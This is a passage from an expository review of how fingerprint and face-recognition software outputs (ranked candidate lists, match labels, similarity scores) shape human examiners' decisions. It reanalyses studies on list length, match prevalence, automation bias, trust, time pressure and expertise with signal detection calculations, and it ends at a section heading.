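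In this work, false identifications clustered near the top of the candidate list, probably for more than one reason, and any effect on missed matches was small or inconsistent. Accounts of it often make the findings sound firmer than they are. The study report's own conclusion refers to "clear effects" of ranking on missed identifications. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* goes further, saying that the researchers randomised the order of the search results and that examiners more often identified the top print as a match "regardless of whether it actually was". But in the first experiment, examiners did not identify the true match significantly more often when it was at the top, and the wrong candidates were apparently not in random order.

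No replication with working fingerprint examiners appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The large accuracy study by Hicklin and colleagues used prints from database searches but gave examiners individual pairs instead of ranked lists. A new study could resolve much of the uncertainty by shuffling only the wrong candidates and including enough close non-matches to produce more than a few dozen errors.

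### Longer lists

Lengthening a candidate list gives the true source a better chance of appearing on it. The person reviewing the list must then find that source among more look-alikes, so the success of a search depends on two probabilities:

share of true sources found = chance that the source is on the list × chance that the reviewer picks it out

A longer candidate list can include the true source more often and still slightly reduce how often reviewers find it. Suppose a list of 10 includes the true source 80% of the time, and reviewers recognise it in 70% of those cases. They will find 56% of true sources. If a list of 100 includes the source 90% of the time but reviewers recognise it in only 60% of those cases, they will find 54%.

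Longer lists can also lead to more false alarms. If a reviewer had a 1% chance of accepting any given wrong face, the chance of accepting at least one would be about 10% on a list of 10 and 63% on a list of 100, though lower-ranked faces are usually easier to reject.

*Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) tested how list length affects inexperienced and experienced facial reviewers. The experienced group were Australian government employees who judged lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), a study of eyewitness identification. In both groups, lists of 100 led to more false alarms, fewer correct identifications, lower confidence and slower responses. Police sometimes use much longer lists, such as the 243-image list in the Robert Williams wrongful arrest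 case in Michigan.

The fingerprint experiments had found no effect of list length on misses, but they compared only lists of 10 and 20 candidates. They also required a decision on every print, whereas the face reviewers had to search the list for one matching image.

That difference may also explain why quick answers were more accurate in the face study, while quick comparisons were associated with more misses in the first fingerprint experiment. Heyer and colleagues found that reviewers who answered correctly usually did so quickly, while those whose search failed went on to guess, often wrongly. Someone who responds quickly to a list of faces may have spotted the right person straight away, but an examiner may also reach a quick decision on a single pair of prints by dismissing it too soon. An agency should therefore be wary of a face identification made only after a long, unsuccessful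 search.

Even short lists can be difficult. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested Australian passport staff on lists of eight faces, which commercial software had selected from more than a million passport photographs. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring wrong face with a match. They showed the faces in random order so that rank could not influence the results. Participants had 18 seconds to choose a face or decide that none matched.

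The 24 facial reviewers, who typically checked about 60 candidate lists a day, got 48.1% of the lists right, about the same as the 47.6% for a comparison group of 48 untrained students and members of the public. Seven specialist examiners got 69.1% right. Years of employment did not predict accuracy in either group of staff, so practice alone apparently did not help. The examiners may have benefited from better training, regular feedback or natural ability, but the study could not show which.

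Examiners did better mainly because they chose fewer wrong faces. They were as likely as the other groups to say that no match was present when there was one, so their expertise protected more against false identifications than against missed matches. There were only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

The two photographs of an adult were nearly ten years apart on average, so the test was harder than many face-matching tasks in that respect. Ageing cannot explain the errors on lists without a match, though. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the software's ability to find very similar strangers in a huge database. They estimated that human error could halve the accuracy of a face search under the conditions they tested. In a separate benchmark on 1.6 million police photographs, the same software had placed a match in its top eight about 90% of the time.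 If reviewers recognised only half of those matches, the search would succeed about 45% of the time.

The layout of a list may matter too. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) gave 180 untrained people lists of 50 faces in a simulation of the system used by Italian police. Participants first studied the target face for five seconds and could bring it back to compare faces side by side. Those who saw a grid of several faces at once answered 67% of the lists correctly, compared with 57% for those who saw one face at a time and 56% for those who saw a column of four.

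When the target was absent, participants using the grid also chose a wrong face less often, on 28% of lists compared with about 40% for the other layouts. People who made more side-by-side comparisons tended to do slightly worse, perhaps because they made them when they were unsure. The researchers did not vary the length of the list or the rank of the target, so these results are not a replication of the fingerprint work.

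### When matches are rare

White and colleagues put a match in half of their lists to collect enough data in a short session. Passport staff encounter matches far less often, since by one estimate only about 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent. That difference could affect the staff's accuracy, because people are more likely to overlook things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the low prevalence effect and have found it among airport baggage screeners and doctors.

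Growns and Kukucka (2021), in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, tested how the proportion of matching pairs affects the judgments of 287 people without forensic training. Each participant judged 100 pairs of fingerprints, of which 10%, 50% or 90% came from the same finger, and half of the participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Among those who received feedback, people who rarely saw matches missed more of them, and people who mostly saw matches made more false identifications. Without feedback, the proportion of matches had no such effect. The changes came mainly from how much evidence participants required before calling a pair a match, rather than from how well they could tell matches from non-matches.

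Few of the comparisons in a candidate list are true matches, even when searches often succeed. A list of 20 different people's prints can contain only one true source, so at most 5% of the comparisons are true matches. If 22% of searches led to an identification, as at the Houston laboratory, about 1% of the comparisons would be matches. An examiner who has rejected hundreds of candidates in a row might well become reluctant to identify the next one.

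It is unclear how far the feedback result applies to casework. Examiners seldom learn for certain whether they were right, which might weaken the effect. But they know from long experience that most candidates are wrong, whereas the volunteers could learn how common matches were only from feedback.

Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, tested whether forensic education protects against the influence of match prevalence. About 110 forensic science students and a similar number of untrained people compared fingerprints and received feedback. Mated pairs made up either 50% or 90% of the comparisons, so matches were never rare. Raising the proportion to 90% increased false identifications from 45% to 70% of non-mated pairs and reduced misses from 29% to 13% of mated pairs. The students were slightly better at telling mated from non-mated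 pairs, but the proportion of matches shifted their answers just as much. Half of the students had no training in fingerprint examination, and the study included no working examiners.

Growns and colleagues worried about false identifications because they thought examiners see mostly matching pairs in casework. That may be true when police submit a likely suspect's prints, but most pairs from candidate lists do not match. The same examiner could therefore become too ready to identify suspects supplied by detectives and too reluctant to identify candidates supplied by software.

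Matches also become rarer further down the list. In Dror and Wertheim's first experiment, the top candidate was the true match in a quarter of all lists, far more often than the candidate in any other position. In real searches too, most of the matches an AFIS finds are at the top. An examiner who has learned this has good reason to look longer at the first candidate and to expect a match there. But when the true source is missing from the database, this expectation makes a false identification more likely.

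## How match labels and similarity scores shift a judgement

A "match" label or a similarity score can influence an examiner even without a ranked list. This effect is easier to measure than the effect of a ranking, because researchers can show the same pair of images with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. They have done this mainly with faces. In the face experiments below, the people who saw labels and scores were students or other members of the public, not working examiners.

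### How a label changes the answer

In signal detection theory, a person answers "same" when the impression of similarity between two images exceeds some standard. Mated pairs give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds of pair overlap, so any standard lets through some non-mated pairs and rejects some mated ones. Turning round the earlier formulas for d' and c gives the share of each kind that the person accepts:

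share of mated pairs accepted = Φ(d'/2 − c)

share of non-mated pairs accepted = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

where Φ is the reverse of z.

In the earlier invented example, a "match" label made an examiner with a d' of 2 readier to answer "same". A "different" label would do the opposite:

| Label | c | Mated pairs accepted | Non-mated pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| "Match" | −0.5 | 93% | 31% |
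| "Different" | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |

d' is the same in all three rows, so whether the labels help depends on how often they are right. With equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs, the examiner working alone is right 84% of the time. Labels that are right 90% of the time raise this to 91%, and labels that are right only half the time lower it to 81%.

Relying on a label can therefore be reasonable. If the software is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the examiner's, the most accurate policy is to rely on it even more. The shift in c that minimises total errors is the natural logarithm of the odds that the label is right, divided by d', or ln(9)/2 ≈ 1.1 here. An examiner who shifts by that much is right 93% of the time, more often than either the software or the examiner working alone. But this examiner also accepts 54% of the non-mated pairs that the software wrongly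 labels a "match", which makes the policy a poor choice if a false identification can send someone to prison.

### Labels that people tried to ignore

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) modelled their task on airport passport gates, where software compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph and an officer supervises. They ran three experiments with 30 undergraduates in each. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, and in 195 of them both faces belonged to the same person. A coloured label in the corner of the screen read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The researchers assigned the labels themselves. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved".

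The first group was told to ignore the labels because some were wrong. These students still judged mated pairs more accurately when the label was right (81% correct) than when it was wrong (72%). For non-mated pairs, the figures were 69% and 61%.

The second group knew that most labels were right and were instructed to check each pair carefully. Their accuracy fell from 85% with right labels to 66% with wrong ones on mated pairs, and from 70% to 48% on non-mated pairs, roughly double the first group's gap. Checking the software's answer is closer to what agencies ask of their staff than ignoring it. It seems to have made these students more open to influence, although the two groups' accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs did not differ significantly.

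The third group received feedback on every answer in the first third of the test and saw no wrong labels until the final third. In that final third, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones on mated pairs, and 39 points lower on non-mated pairs. The 39-point figure is uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled non-mated pair in that part of the test. But this group did significantly worse on wrongly labelled pairs than the students who had tried to ignore the labels. Good software could have the same effect on its users after a long run of right answers.

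### Diverted attention or a shifted criterion

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that students who had learned to trust the labels attended to them at the expense of the faces. If so, labels should make people worse at telling mated from non-mated pairs, which would lower d'. If labels only shift the criterion, c should change while d' stays about the same.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested these predictions on 376 volunteers in Maryland, excluding 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity photographs. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw no labels. The other two saw each pair labelled "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one. One of these groups was told that the labels came from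 a computer, and the other that they came from a human reviewer. Each pair had the right label for half of the people in these two groups and the wrong label for the rest.

The table sets their results beside those from Fysh and Bindemann's first two experiments, regrouped by what the label read. (For those two, d' and c follow approximately from the published averages.)

| Experiment | Label | Mated pairs accepted | Non-mated pairs accepted | d' | c |
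|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, ignoring labels | "Same" | 81% | 39% | 1.16 | −0.30 |
| | "Unresolved" | 76% | 37% | 1.04 | −0.19 |
| | "Different" | 72% | 31% | 1.08 | −0.04 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, checking labels | "Same" | 85% | 52% | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| | "Unresolved" | 74% | 31% | 1.14 | −0.07 |
| | "Different" | 66% | 30% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Howard and colleagues | "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
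| | None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| | "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

In all three experiments, the criterion (c) rises from "same" to "different" labels, whereas sensitivity (d') follows no consistent pattern, which favours a shifted criterion over diverted attention. Fysh and Bindemann grouped the pairs by whether the label was correct, and this can make a shift in criterion look like a change in sensitivity. The correctly labelled group combines mated pairs marked "same" with non-mated pairs marked "different", and a shift in criterion raises accuracy on both. In their second experiment, this grouping gives a d' of about 1.6 for correctly labelled pairs and 0.4 for wrongly labelled ones. Diverted attention therefore looked plausible, as though a wrong label left people barely able to tell faces apart.

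Some loss of attention remains possible. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, sensitivity (d') was lowest when the label read "same". The confidence intervals overlapped, but this does not rule out a difference. The labels had a modest influence, moving ratings by an average of 0.39 of a point. Howard and colleagues describe the effect as a full step on the rating scale, but this is accurate only near the middle, between "I am not sure" and the answers beside it.

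Labels from a supposed human had almost the same effect as labels from a supposed computer. People accepted more non-mated pairs labelled "same" than labelled "different". The difference was 8.7 percentage points when they thought a computer had supplied the labels and 8.3 points when they thought a person had. Yet 18% of those asked about other people's ability to identify a face said they did not trust it, compared with 8% of those asked about a computer's. The apparent automation bias in this task may therefore be a more general tendency to go along with whatever answer is supplied. A second examiner who knows a colleague's conclusion could be influenced just as much.

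A shift in an examiner's criterion for a match is also harder for a supervisor to notice than a lapse in attention. An examiner could study two images for an hour and make detailed notes, but still declare a match on less resemblance than usual.

Signal detection theory can't explain why the decision criterion, c, moved. The label may lead people to require less resemblance before answering "same", or it may make the faces look more alike. If it makes every pair look more alike by the same amount, the two explanations predict identical answers. One way to investigate is to ask people how alike the faces look as well as whether they show the same person.

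### Scores that changed impressions but not choices

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka had 149 American adults, recruited online, act as facial examiners. Each person reviewed the results of two mock database searches. In one, a surveillance image of an armed robber appeared beside each of three candidates, who had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's resemblance to the robber from 1 to 7, then picked one candidate or answered "none of them".

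The other search concerned a different robbery and came with biographical details instead of scores. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery happened, and one had served in the military. In both searches, the researchers randomly assigned the scores or details to the faces.

| Information beside the candidate | Average similarity rating | Share of picks |
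|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The shares cover only the participants who picked someone, 110 in the search with scores and 84 in the other. All of them were wrong, because the candidates were presumably innocent lookalikes the researchers had found online. Nearly three-quarters of participants picked someone in the search with scores, even though the resemblance was not close. Students who rated the faces beforehand gave no candidate an average above 3.73 out of 7.

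People rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the robber but were no more likely to pick him. The scores may have influenced impressions too weakly to change many choices, especially as all three were high. But with only 110 picks, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, since the top-scored candidate's true share of picks could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 43%. When Dror and Wertheim exaggerated the differences between AFIS scores, they likewise found no significant effect on fingerprint examiners' misses.

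Even the effect on the ratings has another possible explanation. The researchers shuffled the faces but not the scores, so the first candidate on the page always had 98, the second 90 and the third 84. Participants may have rated the first man higher because he came first. It was similarly hard to separate the effect of position from that of resemblance in the experiments with ranked fingerprint lists.

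The criminal record did affect choices. The man with past convictions received about half of the picks, when chance would have given him a third. The effect on ratings was less clear, because participants rated him as looking significantly more like the robber than the man with military service, but the overall difference among the three men narrowly missed statistical significance. Twenty-two participants picked the man who could not have committed the crime because he was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some of them noticed the prison sentence but not its dates. Many participants evidently did not read closely, since only 14% made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true.

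Race could account for the difference between the two searches, so these results do not show that a criminal record biases people more than a score does. All the faces in the search with scores were White, all those in the other search were Black, and 69% of the participants were White. People generally find faces of another race harder to compare, and difficult comparisons leave more room for bias.

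The design could also show only how scores mislead people. Neither search included the real robber, and the scores were random, so they could not help people the way a good system's scores often would in casework.

### Better than alone, worse than the software

In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested whether people benefit from software that is usually right. In five experiments, British adults recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with an on-screen line such as "Computer says: same". Most participants knew how accurate the system was, and the researchers told them to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

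| System | System's accuracy | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Label and score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Label only | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Label only, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Label only, errors on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Label only, errors on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Each row describes a group of 38 to 53 people. Comparison groups that received no help in the second half barely changed, so people gained 7 to 10 percentage points from an accurate system. Every group would have done better by copying all of the system's answers.

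Participants scored lower than the system partly because they overturned some of its right answers. The system in the first row was right on 82 of the 84 pairs, while the average participant was right on about 70. To end up with that score, the average participant would have had to overturn 14% of the system's right answers if they caught neither of its errors, or 17% if they caught both.

People also accepted some of the system's errors. On the few pairs that this system got wrong, they were less accurate than people who had judged the same pairs alone, by 5 percentage points for mated pairs and 15 points for non-mated pairs. To test whether people would catch obvious mistakes, the last experiment included a system that was wrong only on pairs that about 90% or more of people had judged correctly alone. Accuracy still fell on those pairs when the system mislabelled them.

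People did not follow the system's suggestions blindly. A system that was right only 54.8% of the time did not significantly change their accuracy, whether or not they knew how inaccurate it was. People who trust automation more also tend to benefit more from an accurate system, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*.

In these experiments, the neural network behind the simulated system had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers created errors by reversing some of its answers. Two later studies used real answers from software.

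Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave Londoners the output of a system that was right on all 160 pairs in the test, 16 of which showed different people. Participants judged each pair first without the output and then with it, knowing that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. Their accuracy improved with the output, but no participant reached 100%. Because the system made no errors in the test, every override was a case of under-reliance.

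In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used a system that made 14 real errors on 192 pairs. In their first experiment, 94 people from German universities did about 19% better on pairs the system judged correctly than on pairs it got wrong. The labels probably caused only part of that difference, because pairs that software gets wrong tend to be harder for people too. As a group, the participants again did no better than the system. Between 30 and 40 of them beat it when they had its advice, depending on how accurate they believed it to be. But 30 also beat it without advice, so a person who outperforms the software hasn't necessarily benefited from it.

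### Whether scores help more than labels

A reviewer could in principle use a similarity score to decide when to doubt the software. A pair that scores just above the match threshold is more likely to be a false match than one that scores far above it, but both get the same label.

Carragher and Hancock tested whether people do better when they see a similarity score as well as a match label, under conditions that favoured the score. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and participants knew that the threshold was 0.50. The system's two errors scored 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any of its right answers, so anyone who overruled it only on the closest scores would have caught both. Yet people who saw the score and the label did not improve significantly more than people who saw the label alone. But catching two errors in 84 pairs could have added only 2.4 percentage points to accuracy, so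 most of the possible improvement would have come from overturning fewer of the system's right answers.

Mueller and colleagues showed 54 people a similarity score and 56 a match label. The two groups distinguished mated from non-mated pairs equally well, but those shown scores were less inclined to answer "same". They also changed their confidence more when the score was far from the threshold, whereas people shown labels changed theirs just as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend always showing the score.

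The evidence that labels themselves create a bias towards "same" is weaker. The researchers tested the two groups one after the other, without randomly assigning people to them. They also tested 111 people who saw no computer output, and these people did not lean towards "same" significantly more or less than the label group did when unaided. Since 90% of the pairs were mated, people had reason to lean that way even without a label. The scores may have reduced that tendency, rather than the labels increasing it.

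In their third experiment, with 75 people, Kokje and colleagues compared showing a match label alone with showing a label and a similarity score. Adding the score improved accuracy slightly and made people more certain of their answers, but did not help them reject wrong labels. Greater certainty would be a drawback for an examiner who may have to testify if it did not come with a better chance of catching the software's errors.

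Scores therefore seem somewhat more useful than labels, mainly because people can use them to judge how much weight to give the software, but they don't reliably expose its errors. The benefit might also be smaller in casework. Mueller and colleagues rescaled their scores so that the threshold fell at 0.5 and explained this to participants, whereas an AFIS score may have no obvious scale and no match threshold.

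### The break-even point for human review

People who review software's answers improve on its accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. If the software is right a share *a* of the time and reviewers overturn a share *o* of its right answers, they must catch more than this share of its errors:

break-even share = a × o / (1 − a)

Suppose that the software is right 92.5% of the time and reviewers overturn 5% of its right answers. In 1,000 pairs, it gives 925 right answers and 75 wrong ones. The reviewers spoil about 46 of the right answers, so they must catch more than 46 of the 75 errors, or about 62%, to add anything. The requirement rises steeply as software improves:

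| Software's accuracy | Errors to catch if reviewers overturn 5% of right answers | Errors to catch if they overturn 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 92.5% | 62% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | Impossible | 99% |

Carragher and Hancock's participants always scored well below the accuracy of the system they were using. When the system was 97.6% accurate, they overturned at least 14% of its correct answers, so they would have scored below it even if they had caught all its errors.

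This calculation counts every error equally, but courts do not. When reviewers check only "match" labels, each error they catch prevents a false identification, and each correct label they overturn loses a true match. If a false identification is ten times as bad as a missed match, the reviewers in the example need to catch only about 6% of the errors, rather than 62%.

Whether review helps also depends on how many of the software's matches are wrong. The untrained volunteers in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, who saw no labels, rejected between 79% and 92% of false matches but also a third of true ones. At those rates, review would reduce total errors only if more than about 27% to 29% of the software's matches were false. At a passport gate, where nearly every traveller is genuine, review would add errors. In the earlier example of a search through 10 million entries,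 about 95% of the candidates above the threshold were wrong, so review would remove far more errors than it introduced. The volunteers probably rejected a larger share of true matches than reviewers would in practice, because the researchers had chosen the true matches with the lowest algorithm scores above the strictest threshold.

Agencies could also collect the human and software judgements separately and combine them, for example by averaging. Phillips and Jeckeln (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, found that this helps most when the person and the software are similarly accurate. This held for people ranging from novices to professional forensic face examiners, and even people who were substantially less accurate than the software could improve the result. Combining the software's judgement with only some people's judgements worked better than using the software alone or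 combining it with everyone's. But the benefit depends on the person judging independently, which is a reason to withhold the software's advice until they have decided. If an examiner has already seen a "match" label, their judgement may partly repeat the software's answer, which averaging would then count twice.

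## Time pressure, trust and expertise

Two people can give very different weight to the same software label on the same pair of faces, perhaps because they differ in how long they looked, what they have heard about the software, how much they trust it or how good they are at the task. Each of these factors could change how often people accept wrong output, right output or both. If acceptance of both changes equally, people trade one kind of error for another, with less over-reliance and more under-reliance, or the reverse. They use the software better only when they become more selective about which output they accept.

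Selectiveness is hard to measure with realistic software because good software is rarely wrong. In most of the face experiments below, each person saw between two and a dozen software errors, so the findings about incorrect output are much less certain than those about correct output.

### Less time to look

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 members of the American public on 78 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then answered "same" or "different" and rated their confidence, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. It made six errors, two at each viewing time.

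| Viewing time | Right before advice | Right after advice | Answers changed | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

(The figures before advice follow from the published averages.)

The system helped most when people had the least time, adding about 15 percentage points at 2 seconds and 12 at 10 seconds. People also changed more of their answers under time pressure. As Hua and colleagues point out, they made more mistakes when rushed, so their answers differed from the system's more often. This gave them more chances to accept a correct suggestion. But time pressure did not make them much more willing to accept one, since the number of changes divided by the approximate number of disagreements was nearly the same at every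 viewing time (48%, 49% and 46%).

Wrong advice lowered accuracy at all three viewing times. The researchers had predicted the largest fall at 2 seconds, but the size of the fall did not differ significantly between viewing times. The falls in the table do trend in the predicted direction, and with only two errors at each viewing time, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

People's confidence in their first answer had a clearer influence. The less sure they were, the more often they switched to the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When it was right, they switched on 30% of the pairs where they had guessed, 16% where they had answered "probably" and 7% where they had answered "definitely". When it was wrong, the figures were 33%, 15% and 7%.

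This lack of selectiveness may have arisen partly because participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer. An examiner who disagrees with the software can go back to the images. Time pressure in a laboratory also tends to come from a backlog of cases rather than a limit on how long an image is shown.

The same researchers had run an earlier experiment with an easier face test. The results followed the same pattern but were not significant, despite a large sample. The researchers thought that participants had done too well unaided to leave much room for improvement, and they chose harder pairs for the second experiment. Software may therefore help under time pressure only when the comparisons are difficult.

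### What people hear about the software's accuracy

Kokje and colleagues changed what people believed about an algorithm by describing its accuracy in different ways. In their first experiment, each of the 94 university participants judged four sets of 48 pairs, one without advice and three with the algorithm's advice. For those three sets, the researchers described the algorithm as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. It was the same algorithm each time, and it was right on about 93% of pairs.

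People did significantly better with the "95%" and "unknown" algorithms than without advice, while the improvement with the "70%" algorithm narrowly missed significance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three descriptions. The published odds ratios imply roughly these chances of a right answer for a typical participant and pair:

| Description of the algorithm | When it was right | When it was wrong |
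|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate | 95% | 73% |
| 70% accurate | 94% | 79% |
| Accuracy unknown | 95% | 80% |

We would expect this pattern if a low stated accuracy made people more sceptical of everything the software suggests, so that they rejected slightly more of both its correct and incorrect suggestions. The evidence is weak, though. The regression showed an interaction between the description and the correctness of the advice, but no direct comparison between two descriptions was significant, and the researchers do not treat the interaction as established.

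Even if the difference is real, describing good software as mediocre would not improve total accuracy. This algorithm was right about 13 times as often as it was wrong, so a drop of one percentage point in accuracy when it was right outweighs a gain of six points when it was wrong. An agency that cares mainly about false identifications might still accept that trade-off.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that telling users how accurate a system is brings no clear advantage. Carragher and Hancock's participants gained about as much from an accurate system whether or not they knew its accuracy. An overall accuracy rate may be of little use in judging a single pair because it does not show which answers are wrong.

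The second experiment tested whether reliance on the algorithm changes when non-mated pairs are rare. Seventy-eight people judged sets in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were non-mated. Neither overall accuracy nor the harm done by wrong advice changed significantly, although people leaned towards "same" when non-mated pairs were rare. But the 10% and 5% sets each contained only one non-mated pair that the algorithm wrongly called a match, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a reviewer who sees mostly genuine matches will accept a false one.

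The small gain from adding a similarity score, in the third experiment, came only from pairs that the algorithm had labelled correctly.

### When trust helps

Trust seems to make people more likely to accept a system's output, whether it is right or wrong. In the main experiment of *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 160 American adults judged 40 pairs of faces without help and another 40 with a simulated system that they knew was 95% accurate. Before using it, 130 said they trusted it to help and 30 said they did not.

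The people who trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for those who did not. The researchers also subtracted each person's confidence in their own ability from their trust in the system. The larger this difference, the more of the possible improvement the person tended to achieve (a correlation of 0.32).

The system got two pairs wrong. Without advice, both groups had answered an average of about 1.6 of two such pairs correctly. When they saw the system's wrong answer, the trusting group's average fell to 1.06 and the distrustful group's to 1.33. This evidence is preliminary because the researchers had not planned the comparison, and it rests on 30 distrustful people and two pairs each.

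Trust paid off overall because the system was right on 38 of the 40 pairs. An invented example shows how the balance depends on the software. Suppose a trusting reviewer accepts 98% of right output and 60% of wrong output, while a sceptical one accepts 90% and 30%. Each reviews 1,000 pairs:

| Software's accuracy | Reviewer | Right decisions | Software errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Trusting | 951 | 30 |
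| 95% | Sceptical | 890 | 15 |
| 70% | Trusting | 806 | 180 |
| 70% | Sceptical | 840 | 90 |

With the better software, the more trusting reviewer makes more correct decisions but also accepts twice as many of the software's errors. If the agency employs reviewers to catch those errors, this reviewer is worse at the job despite the higher total score. A reviewer who accepted every suggestion would score 95%, the same as the software alone, and catch none of its errors. With the poorer software, trust also lowers the total score.

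Agencies also cannot be sure that raising trust would raise accuracy, even with good software. The researchers measured trust but did not manipulate it, so participants who trusted the system may have differed in other ways from those who distrusted it. Trust also grew with use, although participants received no feedback on their answers or the system's during the test. Of the 30 who began by distrusting the system, 14 said afterwards that it had helped them.

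People's ratings of their own ability were not significantly related to their accuracy, so someone who overrules the software out of confidence may be no better at the task than someone who defers to it.

Some participants did combine trust with good judgement. Fifteen of the 160 got every pair right with the system's help, and another 22 made only one mistake. People who equalled or beat the system had also been more accurate without it, averaging 86% against 79% for the rest. But an agency that looked only at total accuracy could not distinguish between reviewers who used the system very differently. Of the 37 people who scored exactly 95%, eight had accepted every answer from the system, while another eight had corrected both of its errors and overturned two of its right answers.

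### Professionals who saw wrong labels

All these participants were members of the public. They may resemble the many untrained police users of face searches, but facial examiners are better at comparing faces and might also be better at resisting bad advice.

In *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, a University of Glasgow doctoral thesis, Ng (2024) tested this with 28 professionals and 28 novices. The two groups were similar in age and had the same mix of men and women. The professionals included 17 facial examiners, three facial reviewers, two police investigators and six people who gave another occupation.

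Each participant judged 40 pairs of faces. For each pair, they first answered "match" or "non-match" and rated their confidence. They then saw a label that supposedly came from an AI system of unknown reliability, rated their trust in it and answered again. Half of the labels were wrong.

| Group | Right when the label was right | Right when the label was wrong | Trust in right labels (out of 100) | Trust in wrong labels (out of 100) |
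|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 95.4% | 71.8% | 55 | 35 |
| Novices | 87.5% | 68.2% | 72 | 52 |

Both groups did much worse when the label was wrong. The professionals were significantly more accurate than the novices on correctly labelled pairs, but on wrongly labelled pairs their lead was under four percentage points and could have been due to chance. The professionals changed to a wrong answer on 8.8% of non-mated pairs and 14.8% of mated pairs, almost as often as the novices (9.4% and 15.5%).

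The professionals trusted the labels less than the other group did, and both groups trusted wrong labels less than right ones. People evidently suspected many of the wrong labels, yet the labels still affected their answers. Examiners who distrust the software may therefore still be influenced by it, so a laboratory could not rule out that influence by asking them whether they trust the software.

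Ng reports that sensitivity (d') fell sharply when labels were wrong, from 2.93 to 1.21 for professionals and from 2.23 to 0.99 for novices, and that response bias hardly changed. But as with Fysh and Bindemann's results, regrouping the published averages by what the label read gives a different picture:

| Group | Label | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | "Same" | 2.19 | −0.49 |
| | "Different" | 1.95 | 0.37 |
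| Novices | "Same" | 1.63 | −0.31 |
| | "Different" | 1.59 | 0.31 |

The professionals were better than the novices at telling faces apart, whichever label they saw. But the label shifted their criterion by 0.86, compared with 0.62 for the novices. Although that difference may be due to chance in groups of 28, nothing here suggests that expertise made people less willing to follow the label. Expertise protected them by improving their perception of the faces, which would help most on pairs an expert finds clear.

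This experiment is a poor guide to how often examiners accept wrong output at work. The software's labels were wrong half the time. No agency would knowingly use software with that error rate, and so many errors may have made examiners warier than they would be with a good system. Participants also could not answer "inconclusive", and their mistakes had no consequences. The experiment included only 17 facial examiners, and their results were not reported separately, so it cannot show whether the most highly trained people resisted wrong output better than the other professionals.

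Examiners can add more when they judge independently of the software. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a 2026 study of how to present advice, cites work in which Phillips and colleagues combined one facial examiner's judgement with an algorithm's and obtained perfect accuracy.

### Advice from a supposed expert

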